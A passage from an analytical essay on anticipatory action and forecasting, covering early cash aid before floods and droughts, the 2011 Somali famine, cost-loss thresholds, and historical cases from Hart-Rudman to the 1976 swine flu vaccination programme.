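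Christian and colleagues call the result a pure gain. The late group ended up no better off than the early group, even though it had received cash more recently, so the early group had some better weeks and lost nothing afterwards. The reasoning is sound, though the gain is modest. The result is also only partly evidence about acting in advance, because in Nepal the "early" cash began to arrive two days after the flood peak. That half of the trial compares a fast response with a slow one.

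### When early money does more

Other trials found almost the reverse. *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?* (Humphrey and Kurtz, 2026), a review for the aid organisation Mercy Corps, describes a trial in north-east Nigeria that gave households $400 either before or after a flood. Paying early made no significant difference to food consumption, spending or wellbeing, but households paid early reinforced their shelters, protected their belongings and prepared to flee. *Acting before disaster strikes* (Burke, Balana and Clingain) reports that these households also invested more in productive assets. In Mongolia, a payment of $236 before an extreme winter did little for average consumption but helped poorer herders avoid losing large numbers of animals.

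Humphrey and Kurtz think early money protects livelihoods when the threatened loss is severe, the payment is large, and people know what to do with it. The best evidence on the size of the payment comes from Somalia, where the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization randomly assigned households to receive either $210 at once or $70 a month for three months before a forecast drought. Both groups ate better, but a herder can't buy a season's fodder with the first $70, and only the single payment significantly reduced livestock losses in the short term.

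The evidence on severity is weaker, as Humphrey and Kurtz partly admit, because no trial set out to test it. The Nigerian households faced a worse threat than those in Nepal and also received far more money, so either could explain the difference. Researchers also disagree about which floods were severe. Humphrey and Kurtz call the floods in Nepal and Bangladesh relatively moderate, while Christian and colleagues describe both as severe.

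### Somalia in 2011: a warning without a promise to pay

Forecasters gave far more notice of the Somali famine of 2011 than of any of these floods. ReliefWeb's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity* dates the first drought warning to August 2010. It came from FEWS NET, a famine-warning network funded by the US government. FEWS NET and a UN unit for Somalia issued 16 increasingly dire warnings in all. In March 2011 several agencies jointly warned that famine was likely if the April to June rains failed. The rains were poor, and the UN declared a famine on 20 July.

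Donors hardly reacted until then. Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, a report for the think tank Chatham House, counts 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings in the months before the declaration, while funding stayed flat. The agencies didn't increase their funding request either. Donors had given $309 million by 20 July, and the total reached $625 million a month later.

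*Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia, 2010-2012* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013) estimates 258,000 deaths beyond what would have been expected without the emergency, about half of them among children under five. *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)*, a summary of the study by the nutrition network ENN, reports that deaths began to rise in October 2010 and exceeded 20,000 a month from May to October 2011. At that rate, more than 50,000 people died between the start of May and the declaration, in addition to those who died from October to April. At least 65,000 more died between the declaration and the end of October 2011, while the new money was being turned into food and medicine.

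Bailey interviewed donors and aid workers to find out why they had waited. Officials feared being accused of wasting taxpayers' money if the crisis did not come. Such a mistake would be easy to trace to the person who made it and could end their career. Officials knew that paying late also did harm, but gave that harm much less weight. Inside the agencies it was often unclear who had to decide, and staff could feel they had done their duty once they had forwarded a warning by email.

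Money promised in advance would not have removed every obstacle to aid. Al-Shabaab, the Islamist group that controlled the famine areas, had banned WFP and most large aid organisations, and donors' own anti-terrorism rules discouraged them from sending aid there. ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia* summarises an analysis that lists funding as one of five missing conditions, along with presence, access, operational capacity and legal protection.

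But these obstacles can't explain the whole delay. Access was still very difficult after 20 July, yet donors gave more in the following month than in the previous seven. Warnings of the same drought failed to bring enough early action in Kenya and Ethiopia too. The March 2011 alert named an observable condition, the failure of the rains, which could have worked as a trigger if donors had tied money to it, as the UN fund later did with a trigger on the Jamuna. Such schemes are still rare. Anticipation Hub's *Beyond ‘Does it work?’* puts anticipatory action at around 1% of humanitarian spending.

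### False alarms

The officials Bailey interviewed were right that acting early sometimes means paying to prepare for a disaster that doesn't come. An agency can reduce these false alarms by raising its threshold for acting, but it will then miss more floods. Suppose a district has an extreme flood about one year in five. Over ten seasons, the forecasts and floods are as follows.

| Season | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
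|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast chance of flood | 5% | 10% | 60% | 5% | 20% | 5% | 40% | 5% | 35% | 15% |
| Flood | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

Each payout costs 1 million and prevents 3 million of harm if the flood comes. The last column of the next table adds the cost of the payouts to the harm that a payout would have prevented.

| Pay if the chance is at least | Payouts | False alarms | Floods missed | Total cost (millions) |
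|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 30% | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 10% | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The cheapest of these policies includes a false alarm. It also follows the cost-loss rule, under which the district should pay whenever the chance is above one in three. An official who worries only about waste would choose the 50% threshold, which produces no false alarms but costs the district 1 million more over the ten seasons.

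Fixing the threshold beforehand helps keep a false alarm from discouraging officials from acting on the next warning. In season 7, the agency pays on a 40% forecast and no flood comes. If officials were free to decide each year, they would be tempted to hold back in season 9, when the forecast is only 35%. If they did, the agency would not pay before the second flood.

A false alarm also wastes less than its full cost because, as Pople and colleagues point out, the money still goes to poor people. If a payout in a dry year produces half a million in benefits, paying breaks even when 3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 1, which lowers the threshold from 33% to 20%. An unnecessary evacuation has no comparable benefit to offset its cost.

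The Jamuna scheme's two stages also reduce the losses from a wrong forecast. A false alarm at the first stage wastes only some telephone calls, because the agency doesn't commit the cash until a week later, when the forecast is better. Pople and colleagues judge the river forecasts there to be very accurate, but neither their study nor the trial by Christian and colleagues could measure the losses from false alarms in practice, because both examined floods that occurred.

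### From floods to transformative events

WFP could use a few days' notice because it had compiled lists of poor households in earlier years, and most of those households already had mobile payment accounts. The canal government would likewise have to compile its register of incomes before it could rely on a promise to act when the dredgers appear. That promise would also have to last through several elections, whereas a flood fund has to last only until the next bad season.

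Because floods recur, an agency can learn from its mistakes. River records show how large a one-in-five-year flow is, and after enough seasons the agency can count its false alarms and adjust its threshold for acting. For an event that happens only once, a government can still set a threshold in advance, as some long-term planners do, but it has to rely on judgement and may never learn whether the threshold was too high.

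People in the path of a flood also know roughly what to do: buy food, move the goats and leave. But the right action isn't always clear, even for a familiar hazard. Humphrey and Kurtz describe Somali herders in the drought of 2021 who knew the forecasts but hesitated to act on them. Selling animals early would lock in a loss if the rains improved, and moving them could take the family into a conflict. In Niger, where insecurity and crop pests added to a drought, giving people cash early improved food security but protected livelihoods no better than later aid. If people who have lived through many droughts can't always find a useful early step, officials facing something without precedent will find it even harder.

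Finally, cash payments do not change the height of the river, so the forecast is as good after the payment as before it, and researchers can compare paid and unpaid households in the same flood. Lower tolls, however, might keep the ships from leaving and so change the outcome that was forecast, and the canal government has no second canal to use as a control.

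## Historical cases in which the warning was right

Governments can study what happened after earlier warnings, although they cannot run trials on an event that happens once. Four cases are well documented: a commission's forecast of an attack on the United States, Britain's plans for a pandemic, the theory that common industrial chemicals would destroy the ozone layer, and the year 2000 computer problem.

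People remember these warnings because the danger turned out to be real, and that limits what anyone can learn from them. Suppose forty commissions each warn of a different disaster, and four of the disasters happen. A minister who acted on every warning would have prepared for thirty-six disasters that never came. A historian who studies only the other four will find clear warnings and slow ministers, and may conclude that governments should listen to commissions. The four cases can't show how often such warnings are right, but they are better evidence of what governments do between a warning and the event.

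| Case | Forecast | Who made it | Notice | Done before the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the United States | A direct attack on American soil, likely within 25 years | A commission of former officials | Two years | Hearings, one bill and a new review |
| Covid-19 | A pandemic, probably of influenza | Government planners | More than ten years | A strategy, stockpiles and exercises for influenza |
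| Ozone loss | Chlorofluorocarbons will thin the ozone layer | Two university chemists | Eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole | Bans on some spray cans, and a treaty without cuts |
| Year 2000 | Programs that store years as two digits will fail | Programmers | Decades, though most managers listened only in the last few years | Repairs costing hundreds of billions of dollars |

### An attack on American soil

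In 1998 the US Defense Department chartered a commission on national security in the next century, led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. In September 1999 the Hart-Rudman Commission forecast that Americans would probably die on American soil, possibly in large numbers. On 31 January 2001 its seven Democrats and seven Republicans unanimously called a direct attack "likely over the next quarter century". They proposed a National Homeland Security Agency that would combine the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The commission thought the three border services got little attention because they belonged to departments with other priorities, such as transport.

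The forecast was correct but not very informative. The commission gave no probability, and terrorists had already bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, so anyone extrapolating from past attacks would have made a similar forecast. The commission also did not foresee the method. The day after the attacks, Hart said he would have guessed small nuclear weapons in three American cities, according to Salon's *We predicted it* (2001). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's retrospective on the commission quotes a reporter who excused the thin press coverage by saying that vague warnings of something bad "in some period of time" don't tell you much.

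Policymakers took little notice. Congress held about six short hearings that touched on the report, and only half of them dealt with preventing terrorism. Only two subcommittee members attended the hearing on 3 April 2001. Both accepted the danger but doubted that Congress would support such a large reorganisation. Representative Mac Thornberry had introduced a bill to create the agency on 21 March, which gained one cosponsor before September. In May, President George W. Bush asked Vice President Dick Cheney to study the problem afresh and report by 1 October. On 10 September, FBI officials told congressional staff that the country's main terrorist threat came from radical animal-rights and environmental groups.

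Hart told Salon that the White House had shut the proposal down. Rudman at first said the administration was trying something else, not obstructing, but in an October 2005 interview, Frontline's *Warren Rudman*, he recalled that word had gone out not to support the proposal. Whichever account is more accurate, faster action would probably not have stopped the attacks. Thornberry's bill, the House of Representatives' *National Homeland Security Agency Act* (2001), would have had the agency start work six months after the bill became law. Even if it had become law the day he introduced it, the agency would have opened on 21 September, ten days after the attacks.

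Even an agency that opened in time might have made little difference. The best-known failure before the attacks was that the FBI and the CIA did not share what they knew, as the sociologist Charles Perrow (2006) stresses in *The Disaster after 9/11*. The commission wanted better exchange of intelligence, but it left both organisations outside the new agency. Under the cost-loss rule, the danger was likely enough to justify acting, but the agency might have averted almost none of the loss from this attack. Rudman said at the time that adopting every recommendation would not have changed what happened.

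### Did the reorganisation need the attack?

Within days of the attacks, a dozen more House members had cosponsored Thornberry's bill. Bush preferred a small White House office, which he created on 8 October 2001 under Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania. Three days later, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Arlen Specter proposed a full department. Bush resisted until June 2002, when he announced his own plan for a department. The House approved the legislation by 295 votes to 132, as Clarendon Live's *House okays plan for homeland security* (2002) reports, and Bush signed the final law on 25 November. The law merged 22 agencies with about 180,000 employees into the Department of Homeland Security.

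On one reading, the reorganisation was impossible before the attacks. The proposal began with one cosponsor and became law less than two years later, and the only important change in between was that about 3,000 people had died. Rudman had told the April hearing that experts expected nobody to understand the danger until an attack happened. Even after the attacks, the law took more than fourteen months to enact.

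The other reading is that the early plan determined what the government built. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs called the work of the earlier commissions an "invaluable starting point" in *National Homeland Security and Combating Terrorism Act of 2002* (2002). Lieberman's bill covered much the same agencies as the commission's plan. When Bush announced his department, a former commission staff member called it an "almost complete endorsement of Hart-Rudman", according to Government Executive's *Homeland security reorganization reflects longstanding concerns*. The phrase "homeland security" also came largely from the commission.

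The two readings are compatible. The attacks made a reorganisation possible, and the commission had made a single department the obvious form for it to take. But the plan's influence had limits. Another commission, under the former Virginia governor James Gilmore, had instead proposed a White House office with legal powers. Perrow argues that the department won because Congress would control it. Both commissions had also asked Congress to give one committee in each house oversight of homeland security. That would have taken power from committee chairs, and Congress never fully did it. Before the attacks, 88 committees and subcommittees had some responsibility for fighting terrorism. By 2011–13, more than 100 claimed authority over the new department.

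The size of the department came from the politics after the attack, not from the plan. Thornberry's bill would have moved four large agencies and four small offices. In October 2001 the commission's executive director, Charles Boyd (2001), was already trying to correct a misunderstanding, telling senators in *Prepared Statement of Charles G. Boyd* that the commission had proposed a "modest reorganization" and not a "super agency". The day after Bush's announcement, Scardaville (2002), in *The President's Proposal to Create a Department of Homeland Security*, judged Bush's version much more far-reaching. Perrow reports one explanation from Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, who said the administration expected to lose and did not want the law to carry the name of Lieberman, who had run against Cheney for vice president in 2000. Clarke was a fierce critic of Bush,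 so he is not a neutral source.

In the Frontline interview, Rudman complained that the department was much larger than he had recommended. He said that a government should reorganise in small bites, "or else you get indigestion". He and Hart had welcomed the new department in a newspaper article in June 2002, so his objection may owe something to hindsight. But he could compare FEMA with the Coast Guard. The commission had wanted both to keep their functions and budgets when they moved. The Coast Guard did, and it performed well after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, while FEMA lost staff and authority and performed badly. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two had very different jobs in the storm and Rudman also blamed FEMA's leadership.

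Much work remained after the law passed, according to Perrow's account of the department's first year. The department had to open within four months, in the basement of a Navy building, and some offices had no telephones for weeks. It inherited 650 computer systems, and Ridge and his senior staff testified to Congress 160 times. Within a year, government auditors had classed it as "high risk". Perrow cites research that mergers in private business take five to seven years to work. If a government merger takes as long, the United States would have had to begin by 1996 to have a working department in September 2001. That is three years before the commission's first warning.

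### Policy windows and ready-made proposals

Thornberry had earlier spent four years urging Congress to put the security of nuclear weapons plants under one agency, but almost nobody listened. Congress created the agency in 1999, after reports emerged that China had tried to steal secrets from the weapons laboratories.

The political scientist John Kingdon explained such episodes in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three "streams" that usually flow separately: problems that officials worry about, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and who holds office. A large reform becomes possible when the three briefly come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. People with a favourite proposal, his "policy entrepreneurs", wait for a problem they can attach it to. In early 2001, Hart and Rudman had a problem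 and a proposal, but the politics did not favour reform until the attack suddenly changed them.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines what opens the policy window. His "focusing events" are sudden, rare and harmful, and the public learns of them at the same time as officials, which makes the problem hard to keep quiet. A slow danger, such as the gradual loss of a canal's traffic, may produce no such event. The canal government might see toll revenue fall only slightly each year and never reach a point when it clearly had to act.

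If windows are short, it makes sense to have proposals ready. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper. They think rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international rules nearly impossible for now, and that it may take a crisis to change this. They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, with agreed limits on unacceptable uses, and to give their AI safety institutes formal powers to respond in an emergency. They concede that crises don't reliably produce good or fair rules. In the cases they studied, governments did best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already existed.

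In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm gives three American examples. Months before the crash of 2008, the Treasury had drafted three pages on rescuing banks. An official commission on cyber security published more than 80 recommendations nine months before investigators revealed the SolarWinds hack in 2020, and the government carried out about 80% of them within five years. Officials who had long wanted wider surveillance powers got them in the PATRIOT Act, within weeks of the September 2001 attacks.

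These examples are weaker than they look as evidence that preparation produces good policy. The Treasury drafted a plan to buy bad assets from banks, but soon used most of the early money to buy shares in the banks instead. The PATRIOT Act shows that a crisis can help pass whatever proposals are ready, including ones kept ready for years because their supporters want them rather than because they fit the crisis. All three proposals also came from within government, as gabsherm acknowledges, so outsiders can't assume the same success. Nobody has counted the drafts that were ready before a crisis and went unused, so no one can say how much having a draft improves the odds of adoption.

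Boyd's advice is also hard to reconcile with Rudman's. Boyd urged senators to create the agency at once because bureaucratic rivalry would return as soon as fear declined "even slightly", while Rudman later wanted to proceed in small steps. A chance to legislate that lasts only a year or two favours one big law, and legislators who know that another chance may not come will add everything they want to it. A draft prepared beforehand can help only if it is specific enough to prevent these additions, and the commission's proposal was not enough to prevent them even though it specified exactly which agencies to move.

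### The wrong pandemic

Unlike the Americans, British planners did not ignore the warning. The government had ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks to the country for more than a decade before Covid-19. Its 2017 National Risk Register estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in Britain. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000, so the forecast of scale was about as good as a minister could hope for.

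However, the same register put deaths from any other new infectious disease at up to 100. The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and covered influenza, and officials more or less abandoned it when a coronavirus arrived instead.

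The difference between the viruses mattered because the strategy was based on how influenza spreads. People who catch influenza usually become infectious within a couple of days, too fast for officials to find and isolate their contacts. The planners therefore assumed that they could not stop a pandemic and prepared to cope with one, with antiviral drugs, a vaccine once one was available, and plans for handling large numbers of dead. Coronaviruses take longer to incubate, so there is more time to trace contacts. In 2003 several Asian countries and Canada stopped SARS, also a coronavirus, by isolating patients and quarantining their contacts. Britain had no plan for doing this on a national scale, and its influenza drugs did not work against Covid-19.

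Officials had some warning of the gap. In February 2016 they rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, which raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. Later that year, a much larger exercise on influenza exposed shortages in hospitals and social care. The inquiry found that the government had not acted on many of the lessons from its exercises, partly because it moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Hallett concluded that better preparation might have avoided some of the deaths and some of the financial costs.

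Comparisons between countries give similar but less clear evidence. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics, with the United States first and Britain second. Both then had far more Covid-19 deaths per person than New Zealand, which ranked 35th. Critics concluded that the index was worthless. A study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (2022) found that preparedness scores did not predict infection rates, while trust in government and in other people did. But Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, corrected for uncounted deaths and the age of each population, and found that countries with higher scores did lose fewer people on average. The United States was a clear exception. The index seems to have measured real capacity, though it could not measure whether leaders would use it.

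South Korea is the more useful comparison. In 2015, MERS killed 38 people there, and the government was blamed for a slow and secretive response. It changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and it strengthened contact tracing. When Covid-19 arrived, the country was testing on a large scale within weeks. The small MERS outbreak had created a political opportunity for reform, and officials had learned from it which kind of virus to prepare for. Britain's forecast was right about the size of the threat, but Britain had no small outbreak to correct its assumption about the kind of virus.

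### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, hardly react with anything, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, argued in the journal *Nature* that this stability made them dangerous. CFCs would survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from ultraviolet light.

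The table sets what scientists could show at each date against what governments had done.

| Date | What the evidence showed | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A chemical mechanism, but no measured loss of ozone | Began to study it |
| 1978 | Computer estimates of future loss | The United States banned most CFC sprays |
| March 1985 | Lower estimates of future loss than in 1979 | Signed the Vienna Convention, which promised research but no cuts |
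| May 1985 | A large seasonal loss over Antarctica, with the cause unknown | Moved towards talks on cuts |
| September 1987 | Strong suspicion of CFCs, with decisive measurements still under way | Agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use by the end of the century |
| 1988 | Chlorine confirmed as the cause of the Antarctic loss, and some loss in the north too | Prepared to tighten the treaty |
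| 1990 and 1992 | Further losses | Agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, then by 1996 |

Molina and Rowland correctly predicted that chlorine would destroy ozone, but they expected a slow thinning all over the world. In May 1985, scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole, having found that October ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. The early models missed this effect, the worst one, because they left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds, which form in the extreme cold above Antarctica and make chlorine far more destructive.

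The case for action had been getting weaker before scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4%. A government that waited for the next forecast, as the cost-loss rule sometimes recommends, would have felt justified in 1984 but regretted the delay when it learned of the hole the next year.

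People disagree about how much credit foresight deserves for the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the talks relied on the global models and set the Antarctic ozone hole aside because nobody had yet explained it. But the delegates had all heard of the hole, and it is hard to believe that it had no influence on them. Wilkinson and colleagues say that international regimes have rarely come from foresight alone, and ozone is perhaps the nearest thing to an exception. Governments agreed to costly cuts before they had proof of the cause, but after the hole had alarmed them.

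The first treaty was too weak to solve the problem. With a 50% cut, chlorine in the stratosphere would have gone on rising. But its drafters had made it easy to strengthen in four ways:

1. The members had to review the science at least every four years, so new evidence automatically came before them.
2. A two-thirds majority, representing at least half of consumption, could speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list. The change then bound every member without another round of ratification.
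3. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive.
4. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped to pay their costs.

Industry's interests also changed. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for years. Once it expected to have substitutes to sell, a ban on CFCs became less of a threat and even an opportunity. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. It was responding to the treaty as well as the science, since the promised cuts had created a market for substitutes.

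Some of those replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, at Kigali, the treaty's members agreed to phase them down. Chatham House offers this as a model of a ready-made agreement, because American officials had a full draft years before political support arrived. The purpose was to limit warming, not to protect the ozone layer as Chatham House says, since HFCs do little harm to ozone, but the example still supports its point about having an agreement ready. It also shows that a flexible treaty can address harm caused by its own solution.

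Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated a world without the treaty, in which CFC production grew by 3% a year. By 2065 that world has lost two-thirds of its ozone, and summer sunlight in a city such as Washington burns skin in about five minutes. Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, estimated that a world without the treaty would also be about 2.5°C warmer by 2100 than one with it. Most of the extra warming would come from the CFCs themselves, which trap heat, and the rest from plants, which would absorb less carbon after being damaged by ultraviolet light.

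These simulations rest on well-tested chemistry. But they assume that growth continues at 3% a year, a tenfold rise in 78 years, and that nobody reacts even as the damage becomes obvious. People would surely have banned CFCs before 2065. The simulations therefore measure the value of acting at some point compared with never acting. A government deciding whether to wait would need to know the value of acting in 1987 instead of, say, 1997, which must be smaller.

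### The year 2000

Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. In 1999, a program could calculate the age of a worker born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99, but in 2000 it would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. Some programmers had pointed this out decades earlier. Most managers began to take an interest after 1993, when the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager published the article *Doomsday 2000* in a trade magazine.

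The consulting firm Gartner estimated that Y2K repairs would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. In late 1999 the US Department of Commerce put the American share at about $100 billion. These figures are rough, because many organisations replaced old computers as part of the work, and it is hard to say how many they would have replaced anyway.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon temporarily could not process data from some spy satellites. A laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome. Power stations, banks and aircraft kept working normally.

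Sceptics soon asked whether the money had been wasted. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries, schools and small firms that had done little seemed to suffer hardly more than those that had done a lot. Italy and Russia are the usual examples of countries that did little. This evidence is better than what we have for the drained reservoir or the canal, because here some people did not take the precaution. But they were not a clean control group. Countries that started late could use software that American and British firms had already repaired, and could concentrate on the faults that earlier starters had found to be serious. Many also depended less on computers.

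Engineers who did the repairs, such as the British software specialist Martyn Thomas, reply that they found and fixed many faults that would have stopped important systems. Their testimony has an obvious bias, but it also points to the best evidence available, which comes from testing. Testers could set a computer's clock forward to January 2000 and see what broke, so for many individual systems somebody had observed the failure in advance. Those observations can still show that the faults were real, even though the New Year passed quietly.

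Both sides may be right. A firm might have 1,000 programs, each with a 10% chance of failing and each costing $10,000 to repair in advance. A failure in any of the fifty programs that handle payments would cost $1 million, while a failure in any of the others would cost $20,000.

| Policy | Cost of repairs | Expected cost of failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair everything | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
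| Repair nothing | $0 | $6.9 million | $6.9 million |
| Repair the payment programs | $0.5 million | $1.9 million | $2.4 million |

Here repairing everything is worse than doing nothing, even though the danger is real and the right precaution would save $4.5 million. Managers therefore have to apply the cost-loss rule to each program separately. Lawyers and insurers gave them a reason to ignore the rule, since nobody wanted to explain in court why he had left a known fault in place. This fear of liability may well have produced too much preparation, whereas voters who fail to reward prevention give politicians a reason to prepare too little.

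### What the successes shared

People acted in time on ozone depletion and the year 2000 computer problem. In both cases, the forecast included a mechanism that others could check. Chemists could repeat the reactions that Molina and Rowland described, and programmers could read the faulty code. The computer problem also had a known date, which made it harder to argue for delay. The Hart-Rudman Commission warned of an attack but could not say when or how it would happen. British planners had a detailed account of how a pandemic would spread, but it was based on influenza, not a coronavirus.

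Both successes also needed agreement among only a few people. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs. Millions of organisations had faulty programs, but each could fix its own without the others' permission and would bear much of the loss if it did not. By contrast, creating a homeland security agency meant taking staff and budgets from several departments, and committee chairs in Congress stood to lose power.

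Finally, substitutes were available or nearly so. Manufacturers could replace the gas in spray cans almost at once and in refrigerators within a few years. Programmers could store a year as four digits. Customers hardly noticed either change. By contrast, the people who warned of an attack could offer only a new organisation, whose benefit nobody could demonstrate.

Four cases cannot show which of these features matters most, especially since they tend to occur together. A clear mechanism also helps chemists find a substitute, and a cheap substitute makes people more willing to believe the mechanism. But the same country may face an easier and a harder version of the same problem. The canal government can replace its tolls with a tax that officials elsewhere already understand, without foreign consent. A treaty against polar shipping would need the agreement of the states that expect to profit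 from the new route.

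## Historical cases in which governments acted on a mistaken forecast

Governments sometimes act early and on an enormous scale in response to a forecast that turns out to be wrong. The United States, for example, built missiles to close a gap with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Two of the best-documented cases are the American campaign to vaccinate everybody against swine flu in 1976 and China's one-child policy. Historians study these cases because they went badly, so the cases can't show how often early action fails, but they do show how much harm a wrong forecast can do and what makes the harm greater.

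### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey began falling ill with influenza. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the sick men had the usual strain, but laboratories found a different virus in thirteen of them, including the man who died. It resembled the virus that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. This type of virus had apparently lived only in pigs since the 1920s, so few people under fifty had any immunity. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the Fort Dix virus. By March, however, nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else.

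In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) reconstructed the government's decision from files and interviews. On 10 March, the committee that advised the Center for Disease Control (CDC) on vaccines met to discuss the virus. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, and few thought it would be severe. They didn't state these figures at the meeting because they regarded them as personal judgements, not scientific facts.

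Three days later, the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memorandum that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March, the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability and was told it was unknown. The same morning he wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". In five days, an unspoken estimate of 2 to 20% had become a statement of certainty, although nobody had found a new case.

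Russell Alexander, a committee member, had asked at what point officials would stop preparing to inject everybody and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected storage because immunity takes two weeks to develop, while flu makes people ill within days and travellers can carry it across the country by plane. Manufacturers had about two weeks to order the eggs in which they grow the vaccine. In his memorandum, Sencer applied that deadline to the whole programme, although injections could not begin for months.

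President Gerald Ford's advisers believed that if he rejected the memorandum, somebody would leak it. On 24 March he asked a group of eminent scientists, which did not include Alexander, whether anyone objected, and nobody did. Ford then announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to produce enough vaccine for every American.

Ford had a chance to reconsider in July, when the programme had stalled because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits. He asked whether anything had changed since March. Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists privately thought the chance was falling every week, but Neustadt and Fineberg observe that calling the probability "unknown" left no estimate to lower. An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, which is unrelated to flu,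 then frightened members of Congress, and in August they agreed that the government would answer the lawsuits itself.

Vaccination began on 1 October, and by mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The expected pandemic never came, but in late November doctors in Minnesota reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, among vaccinated people. After other states reported more cases, the government suspended the programme on 16 December, about four weeks after the first report. Early estimates put the risk of the syndrome after vaccination at about 1 in 105,000, eleven times the usual rate, and the risk of death at 1 in 2 million. Those rates imply roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people.

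### Was it reasonable to act?

Under the cost-loss rule, the original decision looks more defensible than the programme's reputation suggests. According to *Heading Off the Next Pandemic*, the relatively mild pandemic of 1968–69 killed about 34,000 Americans. Suppose another like it was possible, vaccination would prevent half the deaths, and the government was willing to spend $500,000 to save a life. The preventable loss, *e* × *L*, is then 17,000 lives, or $8.5 billion. Dividing the $135 million cost by $8.5 billion gives a threshold of 1.6%, below even the lowest of the experts' private estimates. If the vaccine had reached only a fifth of the population, as it did by December, and prevented a fifth of the deaths, the threshold would have been 4%, still near the bottom of their range.

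This calculation justifies making the vaccine, but it doesn't settle whether to inject people before a second outbreak. Sencer estimated that the vaccine alone would cost $100 million, so storing it would have saved little money. The benefit of storing it was that the government could have waited to decide whether to use it.

By October, the important comparison was between each person's risk of dying in a pandemic and their risk of dying from the vaccine. A pandemic like the one in 1968 would have killed roughly one American in 6,300, and the vaccine killed about one recipient in 2 million. Counting only deaths, and assuming that the vaccine always worked and that there would be no time to give it once a pandemic began, vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about one in 300. Nobody knew the vaccine's risk yet, and the experts might still have put the chance of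 a pandemic higher than that. But after eight months with no sign of the virus spreading, somebody should have asked them for an estimate.

Neustadt and Fineberg are harsher in their closing chapter, *Reflections*, where they call all-out action without "manifest danger" a mistake, partly because it damaged the reputation the CDC would need for its next warning. They think Sencer could have had the vaccine made at once and tied the start of injections to an event everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. Some state officials claimed they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months of such an outbreak. If so, waiting would have led to some deaths in a real pandemic, but vaccination would still have prevented many others.

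In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006), two of the programme's leaders, argued that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little. This is a fair defence of the decision in March, when nobody could rule out a pandemic and vaccine production, which relied on eggs, could not be delayed. It is a weaker defence of the decision in July, when the government could have stored the vaccine and reconsidered whether anyone needed it yet.

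### China's one-child policy

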